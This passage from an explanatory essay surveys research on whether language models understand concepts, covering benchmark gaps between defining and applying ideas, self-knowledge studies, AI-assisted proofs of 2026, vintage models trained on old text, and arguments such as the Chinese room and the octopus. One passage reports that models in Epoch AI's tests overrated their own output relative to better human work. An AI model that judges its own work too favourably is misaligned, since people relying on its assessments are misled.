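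To see how often this happens, the researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. They used the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. These are the error rates for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

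| Task | All models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates in their paper so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 1.

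A model might have a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or no stable idea. To distinguish these, the researchers had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether each one fitted the concept. On average the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and on game theory Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves 2% of the time or less. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed more than half of the editing tasks.

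In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, deliberately getting some wrong, and then graded the answers. In 31% of cases, the grade didn't match whether the answer was meant to be right or wrong. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake in answering and grading. But the test also counts a model as having misunderstood the concept if it only failed to insert a convincing error.

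Some of the main tasks also tested more than understanding of the concept. A literary example might have to concern friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In game theory, the models had to construct payoff tables with particular numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of these game theory tasks but only 17% of the literary ones, which suggests that the calculations caused much of the difficulty. Some prompts about symmetric games asked for a table in which no payoff appears twice, which is impossible if taken literally, because each player's payoffs in a symmetric game must also appear among the other's. This objection applies less to the classification results, and their 28% error rate is still far above the rate for definitions.

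### Whether people show the same gap

Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that anyone who understood the concepts would avoid the models' mistakes, but they didn't give the tasks to people. An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that other people can use a concept without being able to define it. Its author guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models, but neither side has data. Some of the questions were probably hard for people too, since the researchers used a majority vote of three psychologists to decide whether a post from an internet forum showed a particular psychological bias.

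The results show that a correct definition doesn't guarantee that a model can use the concept. But the claim that models misunderstand in ways people don't, and that human exams are therefore invalid for them, needs a comparison with people, which is missing. Lengthening the exam doesn't remove the problem, because when the researchers required several correct classifications as well as the definition, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

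### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark with newer models, but related tests exist. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for self-contradiction on 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers it. A model may get the original question right and rewrite it properly, yet still choose one of the original options. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its properties and then denied that the line had all of them.

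Consistency varied widely between models and between tests. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time in the 2025 experiment but was almost perfectly consistent on several of the new tests. The scores evidently depend on the choice of tests and concepts, so we can't learn how much newer models have improved by comparing the two papers.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes from a collection that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted equation, moving from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of a mistake. The pattern holds only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it used most consistently were no more prone to error than the others. The study covered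 ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. The researchers also acknowledge that a tendency to answer yes could raise a model's consistency score.

Models can struggle even to recognise a correct definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered definitions to make them false. In 69 of them, every model missed the error. One definition described a standby component as taking over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component. The researchers suggest that models with broad background knowledge fill in such omissions and so fail to notice them. Reasoning sometimes made no difference or even did harm. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model had rejected, and in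 some cases a model identified the problem in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway.

Puzzles without words give a clearer sign of progress. Each ConceptARC puzzle requires working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, and the puzzles are grouped by simple concepts, such as the centre of a shape. According to *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on the puzzles about centres, against 25% for the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B. On puzzles about whether things are the same or different, the newer model scored 36% and the older one 5%. The gap between the two groups of puzzles was even wider for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 80% on centres and 18% on same and different. An average score would hide these gaps, though they may arise partly because the puzzles in one group are harder.

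### Whether models know what they know

Models might make up for patchy understanding if they could tell where their knowledge ends. Earlier studies found that they can judge with some accuracy whether they know the answer to a question. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, gave models the harder task of recalling everything they had stored about a person and nothing else.

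The researchers invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, each with one to eight short diary entries, and fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents. For some diarists, the training text also included requests to recall all of the person's entries in order, with the correct answers. The researchers then made the same request about diarists whose entries the model had seen only separately. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly and added none.

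Small models recalled an apparently random number of entries, sometimes inventing extra ones. Larger models increasingly stopped at the right number if they had trained on enough diarists. The size they needed depended on the type of network. OPT models improved at smaller sizes than Flan-T5 models, which began to improve only at 783 million parameters and only on the two largest datasets. Recalling eight entries was no harder than recalling one. But all the models did much better when the researchers put each person's whole diary in a single document, so combining information from separate texts was again an obstacle.

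Prato and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models know how much they know. The results also fit a more modest explanation, because the entries were numbered. A model could have learned each diarist's final number, or learned to look for the next entry and stop when it found none. Either would be useful, but what a model has stored about the French Revolution doesn't come in numbered entries. The largest models in the experiment had only about 3 billion parameters, and much larger ones may do better with ordinary subjects.

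A model may be able to detect that it has stored relevant information, but not whether that information is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares internal activity during correct answers with activity during two kinds of false answers. In the first, the model has stored nothing relevant and makes something up, as it might if asked for the birthday of an obscure engineer. In the second, it follows a misleading association from its training, as it might if it named Sydney as the capital of Australia because the two names often appear together.

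The made-up answers had distinctive internal representations, so they were easy to detect. The answers based on misleading associations had representations that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, true or false. Monitoring that activity could therefore catch many made-up answers but would probably miss a falsehood that appeared in the corpus often enough for the model to learn it.

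## Whether broad knowledge lets a model discover what is not in its training text

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome from published papers alone. In people with the syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold, and the skin turns white and numb. Medical papers described patients whose blood was unusually thick and whose platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, clumped easily. Papers about diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and blood vessels less likely to narrow. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in the cold, but only in patients whose syndrome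 wasn't caused by another disease.

Swanson called such findings undiscovered public knowledge, because researchers had published all the parts and missed only the connection. The inference has the form "A affects B, B affects C, so A may affect C", with the two halves in separate literatures. Working out who was married to the singer of "Imagine" also takes two steps, but a discoverer has to make the inference without being asked the question. If medicine has 10,000 specialised topics, there are about 50 million pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2) that someone could try to connect, and nearly all of the links would be trivial or false. A discoverer has to choose a promising pair, make the connection and judge whether it is worth a trial.

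### Why models had connected so little

A system that has read both literatures seems ideally placed to do this. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why it hadn't happened. Language models had memorised much of what people had written, yet Patel knew of no new connection they had made that had led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that a cure for one condition might work for another.

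Broad knowledge may not lead a model to discoveries, partly because models often fail to combine facts from separate documents unless they write out their reasoning. In 2023, most models wrote out little reasoning unless users asked for it.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, January 2026) gave a more fundamental explanation. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that AI had mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and was rapidly mastering deduction (working out what follows from assumptions), but had no mechanism for abduction (inventing a hypothesis that would explain something). On this view, a model could be trained on everything and still never propose a new theory. The title comes from a letter in which Einstein described an intuitive jump from experience to the axioms of a theory.

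### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence about discovery because the solution to an open problem can't be in the training text, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, people using AI solved hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and late 2026.

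One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, announced a stronger result in November that needs no outside force.

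Another result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind much of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis held that the time any method needs grows at least as fast as 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method that beats this bound for every such c. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

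Models can produce knowledge that nobody had before, whether or not this requires understanding. How much breadth contributes to a discovery depends on where the ideas came from. The best-documented case is a lesser result about the Riemann hypothesis that Claude found in August.

### Two tools from the same building

Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the distribution of the prime numbers depends on the points where a certain function equals zero, called its zeros. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line, called the critical line. Mathematicians could not prove this for all of them, but they proved it for at least a third in 1974, more than two-fifths in 1989 and five-twelfths by 2020.

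In the summer of 2026, a staff member challenged Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). Claude failed, but while trying, it found a proof that at least two-thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line. Alpöge and Furman checked the argument and credit Claude with both discovering and writing it (*More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, 2026).

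The figure of two-thirds was already familiar. Hugh Montgomery had obtained it in 1973 for simple zeros, on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A zero has multiplicity m if the function vanishes there m times over, as x² does twice at x = 0, and it is simple if m = 1. Let N be the number of zeros in some range, counting each one m times. Montgomery's calculation implies that the sum of m² over the distinct zeros is at most about 4N/3. The quantity 2m − m² equals 1 for a simple zero and is zero or negative for any other, so

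number of simple zeros ≥ Σ (2m − m²) = 2N − Σ m² ≥ 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3.

Montgomery needed the Riemann hypothesis only to guarantee that every term in a sum over the zeros was positive. Zeros off the critical line can contribute negative terms, which could hide a larger Σ m². Work published from 2022 onwards showed that the rest of the calculation holds without the hypothesis. Goldston and Suriajaya then isolated the remaining obstacle and asked what would follow if it were removed.

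Claude removed Montgomery's assumption using linear algebra. It arranged the contributions of the zeros in a large matrix, a square table of numbers. Each zero on the line adds one positive component, while zeros off the line come in pairs, each adding one positive component and one negative. Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem, ensures that this count still holds when the matrix covers only part of the problem. A pair off the line accounts for at least two zeros but only one positive component, and this limit is strong enough to replace the assumption.

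In 2000, Enrico Bombieri used the negative components of such matrices to count pairs off the line. Alpöge and Furman knew of nobody who had combined the positive components with Montgomery's calculation. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then showed how close people had come to doing so. Ye combined Bombieri's paper with one by Ram Murty and Alexandru Zaharescu, which contains a version of Montgomery's calculation that doesn't assume the hypothesis, and obtained a bound of about 67.25%, the same as the best figure in Claude's paper. Murty and Zaharescu had finished their paper at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the spring of 2000, the same semester Bombieri was lecturing there on the matrices.

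This resembles Swanson's discovery, except that the two literatures belonged to one field and their authors worked in one building. It also shows that experts can miss connections within their own speciality. However, Ye had the advantage of knowing that the combination would work, which nobody knew in 2000. *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) reaches the same 67.25% more directly, so the matrix wasn't essential either.

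Accounts of the human contribution differ in emphasis. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself do the checking, while the people involved did little more than urge it to keep going and believe in itself. Alpöge and Furman write that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation over two interactive sessions. People had certainly supplied the earlier mathematics and a clear statement of what was missing, and Claude found the missing step.

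### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Alpöge and an internal version of Claude proved it on 20 November using other methods. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct.

OpenAI had already proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the October proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later reduced its argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. At first glance, Keating thought the November proof had "completely different ingredients".

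Alpöge described the division of labour in a letter, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then moved ahead of Alpöge, who gives one example of this and says there were tens.

The example concerns a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which involves counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that vanishes M times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

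number of solutions ≤ d / M.

A high multiplicity gives a tight limit. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times at one point, so the method had not carried over to them. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are established operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would be about √X lifts long, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

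Within five days, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, had cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes this version and a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The explanation connects the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, two long-studied subjects. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These properties are in tension even for ordinary numbers, since a positive whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million.

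On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with the help of ChatGPT, that explains another part of the argument. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) summarises it. Holtz considers a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the sum, taken up to T, grows no faster than about T², because a single zero off the critical line would make the sum exceed that limit. This step uses only results known before 20 November. Proving that the sum stays below the limit is much harder, and the note leaves that to the Lean code, which uses the chain of theta lifts.

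The proof draws on many existing subjects and appears to combine them in at least one new way. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao told Patel in March that proving the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. What people have been able to read so far fits a new connection better. James Maynard of Oxford thought it was too early to say whether the proof also contains a theory-building conceptual advance. If it does, Zahavy's claim that AI can't invent explanatory ideas will be hard to defend, at least for mathematics.

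The models' broad knowledge was probably necessary, because few people know all these subjects well, but it wasn't sufficient. The models could also reason at length and test what they found, and an expert chose the direction. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof still came surprisingly fast. In October, Tao did not expect one before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

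### Research without a proof checker

Models of the same generation do less well at more ordinary research. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

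The difference between a model that stops at its first attempt and one that discards 650 ideas may be partly due to effort, since Anthropic and OpenAI ran large numbers of agents on their problems. Another likely reason is that a bad idea in mathematics can be detected when the proof fails. There is no comparable test for whether an analysis of a data set is dull or emphasises the wrong result, and a model that overrates its own work can't detect these faults itself.

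Medicine is closer to Epoch's tasks than to mathematics in this respect. A model could propose a thousand links like Swanson's in an afternoon, but someone would have to choose which ones deserve a trial, and each trial takes months or years. We therefore can't infer from the successes in mathematics how many discoveries like Swanson's to expect from the same models.

### A model that stops at 1911

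Discovery would be easier to study if experimenters knew the right answer and the model didn't. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues try to achieve this with modern models in *AInstein* by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's vocabulary. This prevents a model from simply matching the names, but the solution is still in its training text, and a model that has stored it may recognise the problem in its new wording.

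Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The solution would then be absent from the training text. Researchers call a model with such a historical cutoff a vintage model.

Much of what Einstein needed for general relativity was in print by 1911. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half what general relativity predicts. The missing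 step was to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, with equations that determine the curvature from the matter present.

General relativity resembles Swanson's case in one respect, because it connected two separate literatures, physics and geometry. But Zahavy uses it as an example of a discovery that patterns in the data can't explain, because there was so little data. Mercury's 43 arcseconds could have had many causes, and most physicists weren't looking for a new theory of gravity.

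To pass the test of rediscovering general relativity, a model would have to produce equations that yield both the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit and the correct bending of starlight. Suggesting that gravity might bend space would not be enough. Experimenters could check both results against measurements. Success would be strong evidence against the claim that models can only rearrange what they have read, but the evidence would be weaker if the model had help. For example, a prompt that asks for a theory in which matter curves space and time already supplies the hardest step. The model would also be given the problem, whereas Einstein had to decide that it was worth eight years of work.

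We would learn less from a failure than from a success, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, including many who understood the physics of their time very well. A model could fail because it was small or its corpus was poor, so failure would matter most if larger vintage models also failed and showed no improvement with size.

### Two vintage models

Nobody has yet run the test with a model comparable to the best modern ones. *Machina Mirabilis*, a small early attempt, has 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, which predates both quantum theory and relativity. When prompted about experiments that puzzled physicists at the time, it gave some answers that hinted that light comes in packets of energy, but its creator doubted how much these answers showed.

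There is good reason for doubt, because Isaac Newton and many later writers held that light consists of particles, so the idea was available in old books. The new idea, which Planck and Einstein introduced between 1900 and 1905, was that the energy E of each packet depends on the frequency ν of the light, according to

E = hν,

where h is a constant. This explains why faint violet light can knock electrons out of a metal that bright red light leaves undisturbed. A model that derived the relation, or even predicted the difference between the colours, would have gone beyond Newton. A remark that light may travel in definite quantities could be either an insight or an echo.

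A larger vintage model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. The cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, since general relativity was already famous by 1930. They suggest testing instead whether the model can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936.

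They also trained a modern twin on web pages, using the same network design and the same amount of computing. On average the twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language skills and numeracy. Such pairs can separate the effect of the text from the effect of the network, so they are also useful for studying attitudes.

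Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. In one success, they gave talkie a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the function that decodes the message. It did this by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus.

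Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The edit is correct, and people had been using ciphers of this kind for two thousand years by 1930, so the model may have connected old knowledge with new notation. But the evidence is weak, because all the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and with a hundred attempts the model could have succeeded by luck. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with more training.

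### Leakage, size and modern judges

An experiment with a vintage model is less reliable if text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. Old books can carry wrong dates, and new editions of them contain modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some got through. The finished model can give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws.

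Leakage threatens some tests more than others. The programming result is fairly safe, because leaked text such as a footnote about Roosevelt wouldn't help a model write Python. General relativity is more exposed, because a single popular article from the 1920s, let in by a misprinted date, could supply the central idea. Experimenters would have to search the corpus for such passages before trusting a success. Measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of events from each decade is a partial check. When Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, talkie predicted those after its cutoff less well, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s. But an average over many events can look right even if one crucial document remains in the corpus.

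Small training sets cause the opposite problem, since they make a failure uninformative. The Olmo 3 corpus is about 21 times as large as talkie's and 250 times as large as that of *Machina Mirabilis*. Old text is also harder to learn from, because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. With the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Better transcription software exists, but it uses modern models that sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues are building their own transcription software, and estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models behind the proofs of 2026.

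Those models also owe much to post-training on problems with checkable answers, and there is no suitable set of chatbot exercises from 1911. The talkie team used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to create its first examples of instructions and responses. It then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade talkie's answers, and trained talkie further to favour the ones Claude preferred. This raised the average grade for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, the team fine-tuned talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website.

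Feedback from a judge model can pass on a habit of writing lists, which does little harm, but it could also pass on knowledge of physics. If a judge trained on general relativity rewards the more promising of two speculations about gravity, it will tend to favour the one closer to the truth, and thousands of such choices could lead a model towards a theory it would never have found on its own. Levine and colleagues hope to replace Claude with vintage models as judges. Experimenters testing for discovery could also let the model work without feedback and score only its numerical predictions at the end.

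## Whether competence learned from text can amount to understanding

In 2022, a survey asked 480 natural-language processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that 51% thought it could and 49% thought it couldn't.

Models have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. This doesn't settle whether such competence amounts to understanding, because some philosophers hold that a machine could answer everything as well as a person does and still understand nothing. Other critics predict that a machine trained on text will fail at particular tasks, and experiments can test those predictions.

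### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't mention this. Searle had no objection to using such programs to study the mind, which he called weak AI. He rejected strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story.

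Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has a stock of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and the rules tell him which ones to pass back. Without knowing it, he is answering questions about stories as well as a native speaker would. From this he argues:

1. Searle does everything that a computer running the program would do.
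2. He understands no Chinese.
3. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese, however good the answers are.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored characters and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If defenders say that his head now contains a second system that does understand Chinese, he objects that this system knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that we can also describe a stomach as processing information, though nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything.

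The stomach is a poor comparison because it can't discuss a story. Searle's stronger point is that the only reason his opponents have given to believe in the second system is the good answers. But he hasn't shown that there isn't one. He relies on noticing no understanding of Chinese in himself, as he would in the thought experiment, and a person may not be aware of everything that goes on in their head.

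Searle's thought experiment also makes the work seem much simpler than it would be. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, so a person doing one calculation a second would need about 26,000 years to produce a single token. This slowness doesn't affect the logic of Searle's argument, but it is a reason to distrust intuitions about what such a process could or couldn't amount to.

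Searle's argument already assumes that the machine answers perfectly, so no conversation could change his mind. When critics point out that we also judge other people's understanding by their behaviour, he replies that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. In his view, understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, which other materials might also have, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. Evidence that a machine understands would have to show that it has those powers, but he doesn't explain how we could recognise them.

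### Symbol grounding

Stevan Harnad posed a related problem in 1990. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never reaches an actual horse or chair. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes Harnad's symbol grounding problem as the question of how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, independently of the people who interpret them.

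Searle thought no program could be enough for understanding, but Harnad was hopeful. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution. The senses first produce an internal copy of what reaches them, which lets an animal compare one sight with another. The animal then reduces these copies to the features that distinguish one category from others, such as horses from cows. The names of these categories form a basic vocabulary, and other words can be learned from descriptions that use it. A child who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn the word "zebra" without seeing a zebra.

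Harnad's original target was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the problem to text, since words are symbols as well. Applied to a model trained on text alone, the argument is:

1. A description gives a word meaning only if the words in it already have meaning.
2. This chain must end in words that someone has connected to things through the senses.
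3. A text-only model has no senses.
4. So none of its words have meaning for it.

People also learn most words from other words, and few have seen a glacier calve or a cell divide. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls this indirect grounding and contrasts it with direct grounding through the senses and movement. A text-only model has an enormous number of descriptions but lacks the directly grounded words they are supposed to depend on.

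Harnad also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. A machine can pass the first by exchanging text, but the second requires a robot that can also recognise and handle the things it talks about. On the grounding argument, only passing the second would show that the machine's words were grounded.

The second premise is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that a word can be connected to a thing only through the speaker's own senses. Some philosophers think other people's senses can provide that connection.

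### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a version of this argument to language models. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things that people use expressions to convey. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand e is to work out i. A text-only model has access to E and none to I, so, in their view, it can't learn which pairs belong to M.

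They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation.

The octopus can handle small talk. When the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it writes "Cool idea, great job!", because it has seen similar replies follow similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and the person asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

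Searle assumes perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predict that a model trained only on form would eventually fail a sufficiently demanding test. When they asked GPT-2 how to fend off a bear with some sticks, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give sensible advice in such cases, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because developers now train most of them on images and human preferences as well as text.

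Breadth may explain more of the improvement. The octopus has read the messages of only two people. If it had tapped every cable in the world for decades, it would have read how to sharpen a spear, how bears behave and how levers work, and could have combined these into useful advice. It therefore fails partly because its corpus is small. Even then, it would have trouble picking out a coconut from a row of unfamiliar objects, and Bender and Koller would count success at that as evidence that it had connected the word to the thing.

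In their second thought experiment, a model is trained on all the correct Java code on GitHub but gets no examples of what the programs produce when they run. They argue that it therefore can't learn what the code does. This seems plausible for code on its own, but a real corpus rarely contains only code. Programming tutorials print a program's output beneath it, and travel guides describe what a reader will see around the next corner. Such text contains information about the link between words and the world, though still in the form of words.

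### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant that models have knowledge but ask what kind. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to answer a wide range of requests well enough. Worldly knowledge depends on a world model, an internal representation whose structure matches that of the things it represents. For example, a person knows that a ball is easier to balance on a box than a box is on a ball because they can imagine how the objects would roll and tip.

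GPT-4 answered this question correctly in all ten trials. When Yildirim and Paul replaced the ball with a sphere and the box with a cube, it answered incorrectly in eight of ten. A person who pictured the objects would hardly notice the change. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. The test used only one pair of questions and a model from 2023, so it is more useful as an example of instrumental knowledge than as a measure of how much of it current models have.

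Yildirim and Paul argue that next-token prediction can produce a world model but doesn't guarantee one, because it rewards good answers and good answers don't require a world model. They don't conclude from this that language models have only instrumental knowledge. They cite Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as an example of a world model learned through prediction, but doubt that the result extends far, because the model trained on over a million games in a tiny domain where every square had its own token. For natural language, they cite a study in which the similarities between a model's representations of colour words correlated with the similarities that people see, but only at about 0.2.

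On their account, worldly knowledge therefore comes in degrees. The evidence for it is an internal structure that matches the world and affects the model's answers. Good answers alone show only instrumental knowledge. They expect most language models to have a partial world model, because a detailed one takes a lot of computation and a rough one is enough for most tasks.

### Meaning from inference and from other people

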